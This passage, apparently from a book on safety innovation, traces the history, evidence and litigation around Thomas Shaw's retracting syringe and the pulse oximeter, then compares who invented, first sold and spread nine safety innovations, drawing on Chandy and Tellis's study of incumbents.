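A needlestick injury occurs when a used needle pricks a health worker, who may then catch HIV, hepatitis B or hepatitis C from the patient's blood. *Medical innovations* (Smith, 1999), in the Houston Chronicle, reported federal estimates that up to a million American health workers, mostly nurses, had such an accident each year, and that at least 1,000 of them contracted a serious infection. Officials had documented 54 cases of AIDS and suspected 132 more. Ellen Dayton, a nurse in San Francisco, contracted both HIV and hepatitis C after grabbing a blood-collection tube that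 was falling off a table.

### A needle that retracts by itself

Thomas Shaw ran a small engineering firm in Texas that handled road repairs and structural inspections. In the late 1980s he saw a news programme about a doctor who had caught HIV from a needle, and he began designing a safer syringe the next day. According to Blake's *Dirty medicine*, he practised on pigs' feet and went through more than 150 designs in four years. A doctor then tested the prototype, which was about the size of a large sausage, on Shaw's arm.

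The National Institutes of Health gave Shaw $600,000 in 1993 to shrink the device, and he later raised $42 million from investors, many of them doctors at a Dallas hospital. He founded Retractable Technologies in 1994 and began selling the syringe, called VanishPoint, in 1997. Like Stephen Gass with his table saw brake, Shaw began as an outsider and became a new entrant.

The VanishPoint's needle is attached to a coiled spring, and a ring holds it in place by friction. The nurse fills the syringe and gives the injection in the usual way. When the plunger reaches the bottom, the ring gives way and the spring pulls the needle out of the patient and into the barrel. The needle is never exposed after the injection, and nobody can use the syringe again.

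Becton Dickinson (BD), the market leader, already sold safety syringes. Its SafetyLok had a plastic sleeve that the user slid over the needle after the injection, and its SafetyGlide had a hinged lever that covered the tip. According to *Amendment No. 2 to Form 10KSB/A* (2004), the 2003 annual report of BD's competitor Retractable Technologies, sleeves of this kind took two hands and several extra steps. A busy nurse may skip those steps, and anyone who does slide the sleeve must handle the syringe while the needle is still exposed.

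VanishPoint's needle was fixed to the syringe, which made it unsuitable for a number of hospital tasks, as the appeal judge Jones (2016) noted in *Retractable Technologies, Incorporated; Thomas J. Shaw v. Becton Dickinson & Company*. It also cost more than a conventional syringe, and its maker did not offer a full range of sizes.

### How the designs compared

In a 1997 trial, 26 health-care facilities around Dallas bought 86,300 VanishPoint syringes and reported no needlesticks. The year before, they had reported one for every 3,288 conventional syringes. At that rate, 86,300 syringes would have caused about 26 injuries. The difference is too large to be due to chance, though staff who knew they were trying out a safety device may have been more careful than usual.

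VanishPoint was the only disposable syringe to receive the highest rating, "preferred", from ECRI, an organisation that tests medical equipment, according to The Gray Sheet's *RTI VanishPoint Syringe Gets "Preferred" Rating in ECRI Safe Needle Study*. By 2004 it was one of four with the top rating. ECRI based its ratings on laboratory simulations and the opinions of clinical advisers because there were few data on injuries. The trade article *ECRI rates performance of safer needle devices* (2000) quotes Janine Jagger, who directed a centre for health workers' safety at the University of Virginia, objecting that ECRI could call a device unacceptable even if it reduced injuries in practice.

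Better evidence came later from 61 French hospitals that bought more than 22 million safety devices in 2005 and 2006. *Needlestick Injury Rates According to Different Types of Safety-Engineered Devices* (Tosini, Ciotti and colleagues, 2010) counted 453 injuries reported by staff, or about 2 per 100,000 devices. Fully automatic devices had the lowest injury rate, followed by semiautomatic ones, which the user triggers by pushing a button or plunger. Shields that the user tips over the needle had a higher rate, and sliding shields had the highest.

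The result supports Shaw's general approach but is not a direct test of his syringe. Pyrek, in *Study Raises Ongoing Issue of Passive vs. Active Safety-Engineered Sharps Devices*, reports that 97 percent of the fully automatic devices were lancets, small blades that prick a finger for a drop of blood. His VanishPoint syringe retracts when the user pushes the plunger, so it would probably have counted as semiautomatic. The more relevant figure is that devices with manual shields caused 10.7 times as many injuries as the automatic and semiautomatic devices combined.

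The French data also show why manual shields did badly. About 29 percent of the injuries happened while the worker was activating the safety feature, and another 23 percent because the worker never activated it. A further 37 percent happened before the worker could activate it, for example when a needle slipped out during the procedure.

A Polish survey of nurses, *Non-Safety and Safety Device Sharp Injuries*, found a smaller difference between safety designs. Nurses had an average of 0.50 injuries a year from conventional hollow needles, 0.12 from automatic safety needles and 0.11 from manual ones. These figures rely on nurses' memories, whereas the French ones came from injury reports and purchase records. The French study did not include conventional needles, but the Polish figures suggest that either kind of safety needle is much safer than a conventional one. A hospital that bought BD's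 shields was therefore probably still protecting its staff.

### Would a safer syringe have paid for itself?

Around 2000 the average conventional syringe cost 11 cents and the average safety syringe 30 cents, according to BioWorld. At the rate in Shaw's trial, 3,288 conventional syringes would have caused one injury. Replacing them with safety syringes would have cost a hospital about $625 more. Patti Wetzel, a Texas doctor who had caught HIV from a needle, put the cost of testing and medicating each injured worker at $2,000 to $4,000. On these figures, safety syringes would have recovered their extra cost even if they prevented only a third of injuries.

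The calculation is rough, because retractable syringes cost more than the average safety syringe and two of the figures come from people who wanted hospitals to switch. Still, the hospital was in a better position than the buyer of a table saw, because it paid for many of the accidents itself. But its purchasing department saw the price of the syringe, while the cost of injuries appeared elsewhere. In *Do GPOs' cost limit safe needle device choices?*, a trade report from soon after the federal law of 2000, a consultant to a chain of Catholic hospitals complained that supply managers still picked one supplier to save money and had not learned to ask health workers first.

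Nurses at Presbyterian Hospital in Dallas rated Shaw's syringe highly in 1996, and the head of infection control urged the purchasing department to buy it. The hospital promised Shaw a contract but withdrew the promise three months later.

### Hospital purchasing groups

Most American hospitals buy supplies through group purchasing organisations (GPOs), which negotiate prices with manufacturers for many hospitals at once. By 2002 the two largest, Premier and Novation, controlled purchasing for about 60 percent of the country's hospitals, according to *Testimony of The Honorable Strom Thurmond* (2002), a statement to a Senate hearing. Hospitals did not have to buy from their GPO's chosen manufacturers, but they could lose discounts if they bought too much elsewhere. Smith reported that Premier had a partnership with BD worth $1.8 billion over seven and a half years. Hospitals in Premier's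 commitment programme had to buy at least 90 percent of their syringes and blood-collection devices from BD.

This kind of discount can shut out a small maker even if its product is cheap. Suppose a hospital uses 100,000 syringes a year. Its main supplier charges 10 cents each if the hospital buys at least 90 percent of its syringes there, and 12 cents otherwise. The hospital can buy 10,000 from a newcomer without losing the discount. If it buys 20,000, it pays 12 cents each for the other 80,000, or $9,600. Buying everything from the main supplier would have cost $10,000. To match that, the newcomer would have to sell its 20,000 syringes for $400, or 2 cents each. Shaw was trying to sell a more expensive syringe, and he said he could not cut his costs until he sold more of them.

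GPOs get much of their income from manufacturers, which pay them a percentage of what hospitals spend on their products. Such payments would normally break the law against kickbacks, but Congress exempted them in the late 1980s. Shaw called the fees "protection money to lock out competitors" and argued that they gave GPOs no reason to cut prices. *Group Purchasing Organizations* (Kanof 2003), a statement for the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, found that the fees at seven GPOs were generally consistent with a federal threshold of 3 percent of the purchase price. A fee of this size is modest, but it still rises with the price of the product.

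The GPOs replied that they saved hospitals money and that doctors and nurses advised them on contracts. Novation said its members saved 5 to 20 percent, and only about $1 billion of its $11.5 billion in annual purchases came under contracts with a 95 percent commitment. A Premier executive argued that hospitals would sign long exclusive contracts with the big manufacturers even if GPOs did not exist. This is plausible, since hospitals wanted predictable costs and large suppliers could offer discounts on many products at once.

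GAO's work gave each side some support. *Group Purchasing Organizations* (Scanlon 2002), a pilot study, found that large GPOs did not always get hospitals lower prices. Kanof reported that GPOs could speed up their selection process for products they considered innovative. But GAO noted that some GPOs, including one of the two largest, used single-supplier contracts extensively, which could reduce competition when a GPO or manufacturer had a large market share.

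Other small makers had similar trouble, including one that later brought an antitrust case over oximeter sensors. The American head of Vacuette, which made plastic blood-collection tubes, said that better products appeared before five- or seven-year contracts ran out. Bio-Plexus made a needle with an inner tube that blunts the tip. It won over several university hospitals that belonged to Novation, but its president called the lack of a contract "an extra hurdle". Competitive bidding helped Retractable Technologies, which by 1999 was selling to 30 percent of Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals.

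### The Needlestick Act

California and Tennessee passed laws on needlesticks in the late 1990s, and at least 17 other states drafted similar laws. The federal Needlestick Safety and Prevention Act followed in November 2000. It required employers to provide safety devices to workers at risk, involve frontline staff in choosing them, review the choice every year and keep a log of injuries. Such devices were already on sale, so the Act did not require new inventions.

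The Act did not favour any design either. An official at OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, said inspectors would not usually penalise a hospital for not buying the most advanced device. A sliding sleeve therefore met the requirement as well as a retracting needle did, much as automatic belts had met the American rule on passive restraints.

Phillips, Conaway and Jagger (2012), in *Percutaneous Injuries before and after the Needlestick Safety and Prevention Act*, measured the Act's effect using records of 23,908 injuries at 85 hospitals between 1995 and 2005. The injury rate had been rising before the Act took effect in 2001. It fell by about 38 percent that year and stayed well below its earlier level through 2005.

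The hospitals had volunteered their data, and the researchers had no comparison group of hospitals outside the Act. Surgery provides a partial comparison. Jagger, Berguer and colleagues found in *Increase in Sharps Injuries in Surgical Settings versus Nonsurgical Settings* that injuries in surgery rose after the Act while those in other settings fell. The Act applied to both, but safety devices had received little attention in surgery. Five years after the Act, almost no operating rooms used blunt needles for stitching, according to *5 years after needlestick law*. If better reporting habits or greater caution had caused the general decline, injuries should have fallen in surgery too. The devices therefore probably account for most of the decline.

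### The lawsuits

Retractable Technologies sued BD, Premier, Novation and Tyco, the second-largest syringe maker, in federal court in January 2001, accusing them of conspiring to keep its products out of hospitals. Premier, Novation and Tyco settled in 2003 for about $43 million in cash and promised to make it easier for hospitals in the Premier and Novation GPOs to buy VanishPoint. BD settled for $100 million in July 2004, four days before the trial date. Companies settle for many reasons, so the payments do not prove a conspiracy.

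The settlements gave the company money, but few new customers at first. They included an $8 million fund to repay Retractable Technologies for discounts it gave to participating hospitals. The company drew only about $31,000 from it in the first half of 2004, so few hospitals can have accepted the discounts. Blake describes similar resistance to a later product, a syringe with a tip designed to keep bacteria out of intravenous lines. Price was evidently not the only obstacle, because Shaw's company sold fewer than 20,000 of these syringes in two years even though it offered to match the price hospitals were already paying.

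In 2007 Retractable Technologies sued BD again, partly over the Integra, a retracting syringe that BD had introduced in 2002. A jury found that the Integra infringed Shaw's patents and awarded $5 million. An appeals court upheld the finding only for the 1-millilitre version, which BD withdrew from sale.

The antitrust part of the case went to trial in September 2013. The jury rejected eleven of the twelve claims, including every claim that BD's contracts had illegally shut out competitors, after more than a dozen buyers testified that the contracts left them free to choose. But it found that BD had tried to monopolise the market for safety syringes by deception, and set damages at $113.5 million, which the law automatically tripled to about $340 million.

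Jones and two other judges overturned the antitrust verdict in 2016. They held that patent infringement increases competition by putting another product on the market. BD had falsely advertised the "world's sharpest needle" and claimed that its syringes wasted less medicine, but its customers were expert committees that gave little weight to advertising. Shaw's company also argued that BD had kept selling a flawed Integra to give all retracting syringes a bad name, much as critics had accused General Motors of doing with airbags. The court called this theory incoherent. Over the period, Retractable Technologies had increased its share of retractable syringes to two-thirds and nearly doubled its sales.

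Only the finding of false advertising survived, and it brought Retractable Technologies no money. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's *Retractable Technologies, Inc. v. Becton, Dickinson and Co* (2017). In a second appeal opinion under the same title, Higginbotham (2019) upheld a ruling that BD need not hand over any profits, because Retractable Technologies had not shown that it lost sales because of the advertising. By then, BD had told more than 750 distributors and all the major GPOs that its advertising claims were inaccurate.

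The jury's rejection of the contract claims is the best evidence for BD's side, but it covers only 2004 to 2010. By then the Act had increased demand for safety devices, and the GPOs had promised to open their contracts. The verdict is therefore weak evidence about the late 1990s, when the barriers were probably highest.

### Who supplied the new demand

Most of the new demand went to established firms. The Gray Sheet reported that BD expected the Act to help its safety products reach $800 million in sales by the end of 2003, well ahead of its earlier forecast. Retractable Technologies had revenue of $19 million that year and estimated its share of the market at less than 1 percent.

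According to the court's figures for 2010, when the market for safety syringes had settled, BD had 49 percent of it, Covidien (Tyco's former health-care business) 30 percent, Smiths Medical 10 percent and Retractable Technologies 6 percent. If Retractable Technologies' share was two-thirds of all retractable syringes, retractables made up only about 9 percent of safety syringes. BD's retractables would then account for about 3 points of its 49, and its shields and other designs for the remaining 46.

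BD had several advantages that did not depend on its contracts. It made all four main types of safety syringe, so it could supply a whole hospital, and its factories could expand quickly. The replacement effect may have held it back before the Act, since each safety syringe it sold could replace one of its conventional ones. But a safety syringe sold for nearly three times as much, so BD could gain from the switch as long as customers would pay. As in the heater example, success under the mandate depended on factories, skills and customers, and BD was ahead on most of these.

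Patents probably had mixed effects. *Innovate4Health*, published by C-IP2, a research centre that promotes intellectual property, credits them with preventing large manufacturers from copying Shaw's design. The withdrawal of the smaller Integra supports this. But the patents also gave rivals a reason to keep selling shields, which the French study found to be less effective. Conventional syringes also remained on sale. C-IP2 puts American sales at more than 1.8 billion a year and attributes over half of the remaining needlestick injuries to them.

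## The pulse oximeter

A pulse oximeter is a clip, usually for a finger, that shines light through the skin to estimate how much oxygen the blood is carrying. Anaesthetists use it to catch a shortage of oxygen before it damages the brain or stops the heart. An engineer at a Japanese electronics company worked out the principle, American start-ups made the device practical, and the anaesthetists' professional society made it standard in American operating rooms without a law requiring it. Nellcor, the most successful of those start-ups, then became the established firm, and a newer company, Masimo, challenged it.

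### Noticing low oxygen too late

An anaesthetised patient cannot report breathlessness, and anaesthetists long relied on skin colour to detect low oxygen. Shosuke Takahashi, a Japanese anaesthetist, recalls in *Tribute to Dr. Takuo Aoyagi, inventor of pulse oximetry* (Miyasaka, Shelley and colleagues, 2021) that a heart monitor gave about 10 seconds' warning of cardiac arrest, whereas an oximeter gives about a minute.

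Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, turns from dark to bright red as it picks up oxygen. Since the 1930s, researchers had used this colour change to measure oxygen by shining light through the ear. But skin and other tissue also absorb light, so users had to squeeze the ear until it was nearly bloodless and take that reading as zero. *Ninety years of pulse oximetry* (Quaresima, Ferrari and Scholkmann, 2024) reports that nearly all these instruments could follow changes in oxygen but not measure its actual level. In 1950 a group at McGill University in Montreal tried one during surgery and found that patients' oxygen often fell significantly, but the instrument was delicate and sometimes burned the patient's ear. Anaesthetists had this evidence of danger some thirty years before they had a practical way to monitor oxygen.

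Robert Shaw, a surgeon in San Francisco, solved the calibration problem in 1963 with an ear oximeter that used eight wavelengths of light. Hewlett-Packard built the first commercial version in 1974. It cost $13,000 and was too bulky for routine monitoring, so most buyers were sleep and lung laboratories.

### Aoyagi's ratio

In 1972 Takuo Aoyagi, an engineer at the medical electronics company Nihon Kohden, was trying to measure how much blood the heart pumps by injecting a dye and watching it pass through the ear. Each heartbeat disturbed the signal. While looking for a way to cancel the disturbance, he realised that he could use it to measure the oxygen in the blood.

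Arteries swell with each heartbeat, while skin and bone do not. The part of the signal that rises and falls with the pulse therefore comes mainly from arterial blood, which is the blood that matters. The device divides the pulsing part by the steady part for red light, does the same for infrared, and then divides the red result by the infrared one:

R = (red pulse ÷ red steady) ÷ (infrared pulse ÷ infrared steady)

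Oxygen-rich blood absorbs less red light and more infrared, so a low R means plenty of oxygen. If each heartbeat changes the red light by 1 percent and the infrared by 2 percent, R is 0.5, which is a healthy value. An R of 1 corresponds to a saturation of about 85 percent, meaning 85 percent of the haemoglobin able to carry oxygen is carrying it. Manufacturers cannot derive this conversion from theory alone, so they measure it in volunteers and store the results in the device.

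Nihon Kohden applied for a patent in 1974, but only in Japan. Its ear oximeter, launched the next year, was heavy and fragile and sold poorly. Aoyagi had to leave his research group for eight years. The camera maker Minolta, which had the same idea independently, released a fingertip version in 1977 and sold about 200. Neither company had an established oximeter business, so both were closer to diversifying entrants than to incumbents. Miyasaka and colleagues blame the slow start in Japan on a lack of business, clinical and academic interest.

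### Nellcor brings it into the operating room

Biox, a start-up in Colorado, replaced the lamps and optical cables with light-emitting diodes (LEDs), which fit inside the clip, and used a microprocessor to improve the calibration. The company introduced its oximeter in 1980 and sold it at first for respiratory care.

William New, an anaesthetist at Stanford University, saw a larger use for the device in surgery and helped to found Nellcor in 1981. Its N-100 oximeter had a small finger probe and a beep that followed the pulse and changed pitch as oxygen rose or fell. An anaesthetist could therefore hear a drop in oxygen while looking at the patient. Nellcor quickly took market share from Biox, which the British Oxygen Company bought in 1984.

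Hewlett-Packard was the closest to an incumbent, but few hospitals used its instrument for monitoring, so it had little business there to protect. William New's knowledge of the operating room probably explains more of Nellcor's success than the replacement effect does.

### A professional standard instead of a law

American anaesthetists also had a financial reason to want better monitoring. Lawsuits over anaesthesia accidents had become very expensive, and in 1982 ABC Television broadcast a programme about such accidents. *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety* (Eichhorn, 2020) reports that anaesthetists made up 3 percent of the medical faculty at Harvard's nine teaching hospitals but accounted for more than 12 percent of malpractice payments. Harvard ran its own malpractice insurer, which asked whether the accidents were preventable. A committee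 that Eichhorn chaired reviewed past cases and wrote minimum monitoring standards in 1985.

The American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) adopted similar standards in October 1986. It only "encouraged" the use of pulse oximeters, because not every hospital could get them yet, and made them compulsory in the first revision, in 1989. The society waited until its members could comply, which is the opposite of a technology-forcing rule.

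The ASA could not fine anyone, but it deliberately called its rules "standards of care" instead of guidelines. An anaesthetist who ignored them and injured a patient would almost certainly lose in court. Liability had discouraged table saw makers from adopting a safer design, but in anaesthesia it pushed the equipment's users to adopt it. They had no older product to defend, and they paid for accidents through their insurance premiums.

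By 1993, 35 manufacturers made pulse oximeters and the price had fallen below $1,500. Japan's anaesthetists published their own monitoring guidance that year. Two patients had died at a Japanese hospital in 1987 after builders mixed up the pipes for oxygen and nitrous oxide, an anaesthetic gas. Takahashi says the accident hastened the guidance.

### Did oximeters reduce deaths?

Quaresima and colleagues note that deaths from anaesthesia fell by 90 percent as oximeters spread. At Harvard, malpractice premiums for anaesthetists fell by a third in 1989 and by two-thirds between 1986 and 1991. Eichhorn treats the cuts as evidence that anaesthesia had become safer, since insurers would not lower premiums without a financial reason. He had led the work on the Harvard standards, but his point is fair.

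It is harder to say how much of the credit belongs to the oximeter. The Harvard standards of 1985 required an anaesthetist in the room throughout, an alarm for a disconnected breathing tube and an analyser for the oxygen supply, but not an oximeter (*Standards for Patient Monitoring During Anesthesia at Harvard Medical School*, Eichhorn, Cooper and colleagues, 1987). Monitors that measure carbon dioxide in the breath were also spreading, and these can reveal a misplaced breathing tube before the patient's oxygen level falls.

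Eichhorn also studied insurance records for about a million fairly healthy patients at the Harvard hospitals between 1976 and 1988. He found 11 major accidents caused solely by anaesthesia, only one of them after the standards took effect. *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety*, a review of the evidence, points out that the difference between the two periods was not statistically significant.

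Eichhorn thought a controlled trial of the monitoring standards as a whole would be unethical, but Moller and colleagues ran one of the oximeter alone, randomly assigning 20,802 surgical patients to be monitored with or without it. Staff detected many more episodes of low oxygen in the oximeter group, but there was no clear difference in deaths or complications.

The trial was large, but anaesthesia accidents are so rare that it could not have shown whether the oximeter prevented them. At Harvard's rate of 11 per million, only about 0.2 accidents would be expected among 20,802 patients, so even a perfect device could not have shown a benefit. The result is still evidence against the broader hope that catching every small dip in oxygen would make recovery from surgery noticeably safer. The oximeter probably prevented some catastrophes, but nobody has separated its effect from that of the other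 changes.

### Masimo and the moving patient

Early oximeters worked badly when the patient moved. Movement pushes blood around in the veins, which adds fluctuations to both colours of light. If it adds 10 percentage points to each in the example above, R becomes 11 ÷ 12, or 0.92, and the reading drops towards 85 percent although the patient is fine. In a patient whose oxygen is below 85 percent, the same error can push the reading up and hide the danger. Barker and Shah's *Effects of Motion on the Performance of Pulse Oximeters* (1996) cites a study of a children's intensive care unit in which 71 percent of oximeter alarms were false. Staff who hear that many false alarms may start to ignore alarms, as the regulator also feared with ground-proximity warnings.

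Masimo, which the engineer Joe Kiani founded in 1989, built an oximeter that estimates the signal from moving venous blood and subtracts it. Nellcor, the incumbent, was also working on the problem. *"Motion-Resistant" Pulse Oximetry* (Barker, 2002) compared 20 models on volunteers. A motorised table moved one of each volunteer's hands while the other stayed still, at both normal and low oxygen levels. The score was the share of time in which the moving hand's reading was within 7 percent of the still hand's.

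| Oximeter | Score |
|---|---|
| Masimo SET | 94% |
| Agilent Viridia 24C | 84% |
| Agilent CMS | 80% |
| Datex-Ohmeda 3740 | 80% |
| Nellcor N-395 | 69% |
| Criticare 5040 (older technology) | 28% |

A machine's regular movements are easier to reproduce than a restless patient's, so the scores may not carry over exactly to a hospital ward. The lead also did not last. Louie, Feiner and colleagues (2018) tested models from Masimo, Nellcor, Nihon Kohden and Philips and reached the conclusion in their title, *Four Types of Pulse Oximeters Accurately Detect Hypoxia during Low Perfusion and Motion*. They wrote that nobody had compared such devices independently before.

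### The lawsuits

Nellcor caught up partly by using technology that belonged to Masimo. In 2004 a jury found that several Nellcor oximeters infringed Masimo's patents, and Orange County Business Journal's *Court Upholds Big Masimo Jury Award Against Tyco* reports that an appeals court upheld damages of $164.5 million. According to BioWorld, the infringing technology was in the N-395, the model that had scored 69 percent. In January 2006 Nellcor, by then part of Tyco, agreed in a settlement to pay $265 million in damages and a $65 million advance on royalties (Nellcor, 2006). It also agreed to stop shipping its existing platform, and Masimo allowed it to sell a new one.

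Masimo's antitrust case brought in much less. Tyco had offered hospitals discounts for buying most of their oximetry products from it, and had cut prices in exchange for exclusive contracts with hospital purchasing groups. In March 2005 a jury found these and two other practices illegal and awarded Masimo $140 million, which antitrust law would have tripled to $420 million. The trial judge upheld the verdict on the discounts and exclusive contracts but threw out the rest, along with the damages. Masimo won $14.5 million before tripling in a second trial on damages, held without a jury, according to Antitrust Today's *Ninth Circuit Affirms Antitrust Verdict Against Tyco in Pulse Oximetry Market* (2009).

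In *Masimo Corp. v. Tyco Health Care Group, L.P.* (2009), the Ninth Circuit agreed that the harm had ended by July 2001. Such contracts can have lasting effects, however, because a hospital that buys a company's monitors keeps buying its sensors for as long as the monitors last. The court therefore let Masimo recover damages for some sensor sales lost after that date.

In *Allied Orthopedic v. Tyco Health Care* (2010), the same court, the Ninth Circuit, ruled against buyers who had sued over the same kinds of contracts. The law firm Morgan Lewis stresses that customers could buy elsewhere at any time if they gave up the discount. The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the 2009 one decided only that a reasonable jury could have found for Masimo. The rulings leave it uncertain how far the contracts delayed the better device, but three years is a plausible upper limit because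 Masimo itself dated the harm to 1998-2001.

Patents helped Masimo far more than they had helped Thomas Shaw with his retracting syringe, and the company came to lead the market alongside Nellcor. It now defends its own position, and sued Apple in 2020, the year Apple put an oximeter in its watches. From 2023 Apple sold versions in the United States without the feature. Taylor (2026), in *Apple ordered to pay Masimo $184M in interest on patent damages*, reports that the interest is in addition to $634 million for infringement. Masimo is now part of Danaher, a large conglomerate.

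### Errors in people with dark skin

In 2020 Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings with blood samples from the same patients. Black patients were nearly three times as likely as White patients to have a reassuring reading of 92 to 96 percent when the true figure was below 88. Quaresima and colleagues also cite a review of 44 studies that supports the finding that oximeters can read too high in people with darker skin.

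Skin colour affects pulse oximeter readings, even though pigment does not pulse and the ratio should in principle cancel it out. One likely reason is that an LED emits a range of wavelengths, and pigment absorbs some more than others. Hewlett-Packard's expensive eight-wavelength instrument had been fairly insensitive to skin colour. The start-ups' cheaper design brought oximetry to far more patients, but it may have lost this advantage without buyers noticing.

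Researchers first reported the problem nearly 40 years before the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, proposed stricter testing, according to Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*. The FDA issued guidance meant to cover all skin colours in 2013 and a public warning in 2021. In January 2025 it published a draft that asks manufacturers to test more people and to classify their skin with a standard colour scale, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists. Makers of existing oximeters that already meet the criteria could submit their data for a 30-day review, and the FDA would publish a list of the models that pass, Undark (2025) reports.

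The draft is not binding, and the FDA had not completed it by October 2026. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing it was only a second-tier priority for the following year. Medical Brief summarises criticism from researchers who called the draft a great step forward but warned that it could cause unintended harm unless the agency refined it.

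The established manufacturers won clearance for new products before the rule was final. In June 2026 the FDA cleared a new Nellcor system from Medtronic, the brand's current owner, which had tested it on people with the full range of skin tones. An updated international standard, which also pays more attention to skin colour, had just appeared. In July the FDA cleared a Philips sensor with a stated error of 1.6 percent across diverse skin tones, according to Pennic (2026) in *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor*.

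A single error figure can hide a bias against one group. Suppose a manufacturer tests a device on ten people with light skin and two with dark skin. It reads 1 point too high or too low for each of the ten, and 3 points too high for the other two. The usual measure, the square root of the average squared error, is about 1.5 points for the whole group. Doctors need to know the size and direction of the error for each skin tone.

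## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Usually one party invented a safety device, another sold it first, and a third brought it into general use. The table lists who they were in all nine cases and what pushed them to act.

| Innovation | Invented by | First sold or used by | Made general by | What pushed them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-point seat belt | Incumbent (Volvo), building on outsiders' belts | Incumbent (Volvo) | Governments | A company president's conviction, then laws |
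| Airbag | Outsiders; suppliers did much of the engineering | Incumbent (GM) | US government | An expected federal rule |
| Cockpit voice recorder | Outsider (government laboratory) | Suppliers | Governments | An unexplained crash |
| Ground-proximity warning | Supplier | Supplier | US government | Repeated crashes |
| Chemical substitutes | Entrants and customers (PCBs); incumbents (refrigerants) | The same companies | Governments, mostly through bans | Actual and expected bans, fear of lawsuits |
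| Hazard studies (HAZOP) | Incumbent (ICI) | Incumbent (ICI) | ICI and trade bodies, then regulators | Fires and late start-ups |
| Memory defences | Mostly outsiders | Mostly outsiders | Microsoft, as owner of Windows | Worms and angry customers |
| Retracting syringe | Outsider | New entrant | Nobody; a law mostly spread other designs | Fear of HIV |
| Pulse oximeter | Diversifying entrant | Diversifying entrant; start-ups made it practical | American anaesthetists' society | Malpractice claims |

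### Invention, first sale and general use

Outsiders invented the airbag, the voice recorder, most of the memory defences and the retracting syringe, and a supplier invented the ground-proximity warning. Volvo and ICI are the clear exceptions, although Volvo started from a diagonal belt that the Swedish State Power Board had developed. Some of the chemical substitutes came from established firms and others from outsiders.

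Many people without factories had good ideas, probably because the ideas took little money or time to develop. John Hetrick spent about $250 on his airbag patent, while Eaton and the carmakers spent $135 million trying to make airbags work. An intern wrote the StackGuard prototype in a few days. But these people had no way to make the rest of an industry use their ideas.

The cases show no clear pattern in who sold first. Incumbents came first with the seat belt, the airbag and HAZOP, suppliers with the two aviation devices, and new entrants with the syringe and the oximeter. Academics and volunteers gave the memory defences away. Being first did not always lead to wide use. GM stopped after selling 10,321 cars with airbags, and the first pulse oximeter sold poorly. First sales, which most research on incumbents counts, are therefore a poor guide to who prevented the injuries.

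Safety innovations usually came into general use only when somebody had power over the whole market. Governments had that power over cars, airliners and chemicals, the American Society of Anesthesiologists had it over its members, and Microsoft had it over Windows, though not over every program that ran on it. Each could impose the cost on all competitors at once, whereas GM had paid for the airbag alone.

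HAZOP is the main exception. It spread through courses, a trade association's guide and ICI's newsletter for nearly two decades before American regulators listed it as an acceptable method. The largest American airlines also bought the enhanced ground-proximity warning before the FAA proposed to require it. The retracting syringe is a different kind of exception. The Needlestick Act increased demand for safety syringes, but most of the sales went to shields.

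The cases differ widely in how long adoption took. Canaries reached all of Windows six years after StackGuard, and Sweden required three-point belts ten years after Volvo fitted them. The oximeter went from first sale to compulsory standard in 14 years, and the airbag took more than 20. The number of parties that had to agree may explain some of the difference. One company controlled Windows, while the airbag needed agreement among carmakers, regulators, courts and several presidential administrations.

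### Where incumbents led

Established firms led most clearly where a safety method protected something they owned. HAZOP helped ICI start its plants on time and avoid fires. Microsoft acted when worms were damaging the reputation of Windows, and Google adopted Rust for Android, which it had to keep repairing. Volvo is a weaker example because much of its reputation for safety came after it introduced the three-point seat belt.

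HAZOP and Rust also change how a company makes its product but leave the customer's experience much the same. *How Incumbent Firms Respond to Emerging Technologies* (Birkinshaw, 2023) followed 58 leading companies in six industries from 1990 to 2020 and found that incumbents coped well with technologies of this kind. Most drug companies were slow to take up biotechnology, for example, but by 2020 every one in the sample got at least a tenth of its drug sales from it. Technologies that changed how customers used a product, such as digital streaming, moved faster and gave incumbents more trouble.

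GM and DuPont are exceptions to the pattern of protecting a plant or brand. GM sold the first airbags because it expected a rule, and DuPont probably led on refrigerants mainly because the substitutes would sell for much more than CFCs.

Having something to protect was not enough to make companies act, and they seem to learn more readily from their own accidents than from other companies'. Airlines own expensive aircraft and depend on passengers' trust, yet American Airlines turned down the enhanced warning system until one of its own aircraft hit a mountain. ICI reorganised its safety work after the third fatal fire in one division, and Microsoft did so after worms spread through its own software. Bhopal is the best counterexample, since many chemical companies cut their stocks of toxic materials within a year of Union Carbide's disaster there.

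This explanation can also become circular, because almost any company that moves first can say afterwards that it was protecting its brand. A fairer test would be to identify in advance who pays for accidents, and then check whether they move first. ICI paid for its fires and American anaesthetists paid through their insurance premiums, and both moved early. Table saw makers paid very little and held back. But paying for accidents helps only if the people who choose the equipment see the cost. Hospitals paid for needlestick injuries and went on buying cheaper syringes, apparently because the purchasing department did not see what the injuries cost.

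### Chandy and Tellis's count

General research on innovation uses larger samples than the nine cases here. Chandy and Tellis wanted to test the belief that established firms rarely introduce radical innovations. They thought earlier studies had relied too much on convenient examples, and that people notice large firms that decline more than those that stay dominant.

Chandy and Tellis took the 49 categories of consumer durables and office products that sold more than a million units in 1994, and searched histories of each for its most significant innovations since 1850. They found 93. Three experts scored each innovation from 1 to 9 on how far its core technology differed from the previous generation's, and again on how much more it offered customers. Chandy and Tellis found reliable information on 64 of them, and counted as radical the 53 that averaged at least 5 on both scales. They defined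 the innovator as the first firm to sell the product, and accepted a fact only if at least two independent sources agreed on it. The work took one of them and nine assistants four years.

Nonincumbents introduced 53 percent of the radical innovations and incumbents 47 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the nonincumbents' share fell from 73 percent before the Second World War to 26 percent after it. These percentages imply about 22 of 30 innovations before the war and 6 of 23 after it.

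Chandy and Tellis suggested that later products were too complex for a lone inventor to develop, and that big companies had learned to behave more like small ones. From the 1950s many split into divisions with their own budgets. A division without an old product has no sales to lose to a new one, even if the company as a whole does. For instance, two divisions of the Japanese watchmaker Seiko competed to develop a quartz watch, and Seiko sold the first analogue quartz watch in 1969 while it was still a leading maker of mechanical watches. Chandy and Tellis had no measure of how companies were organised, so they offered this explanation only as a possibility.

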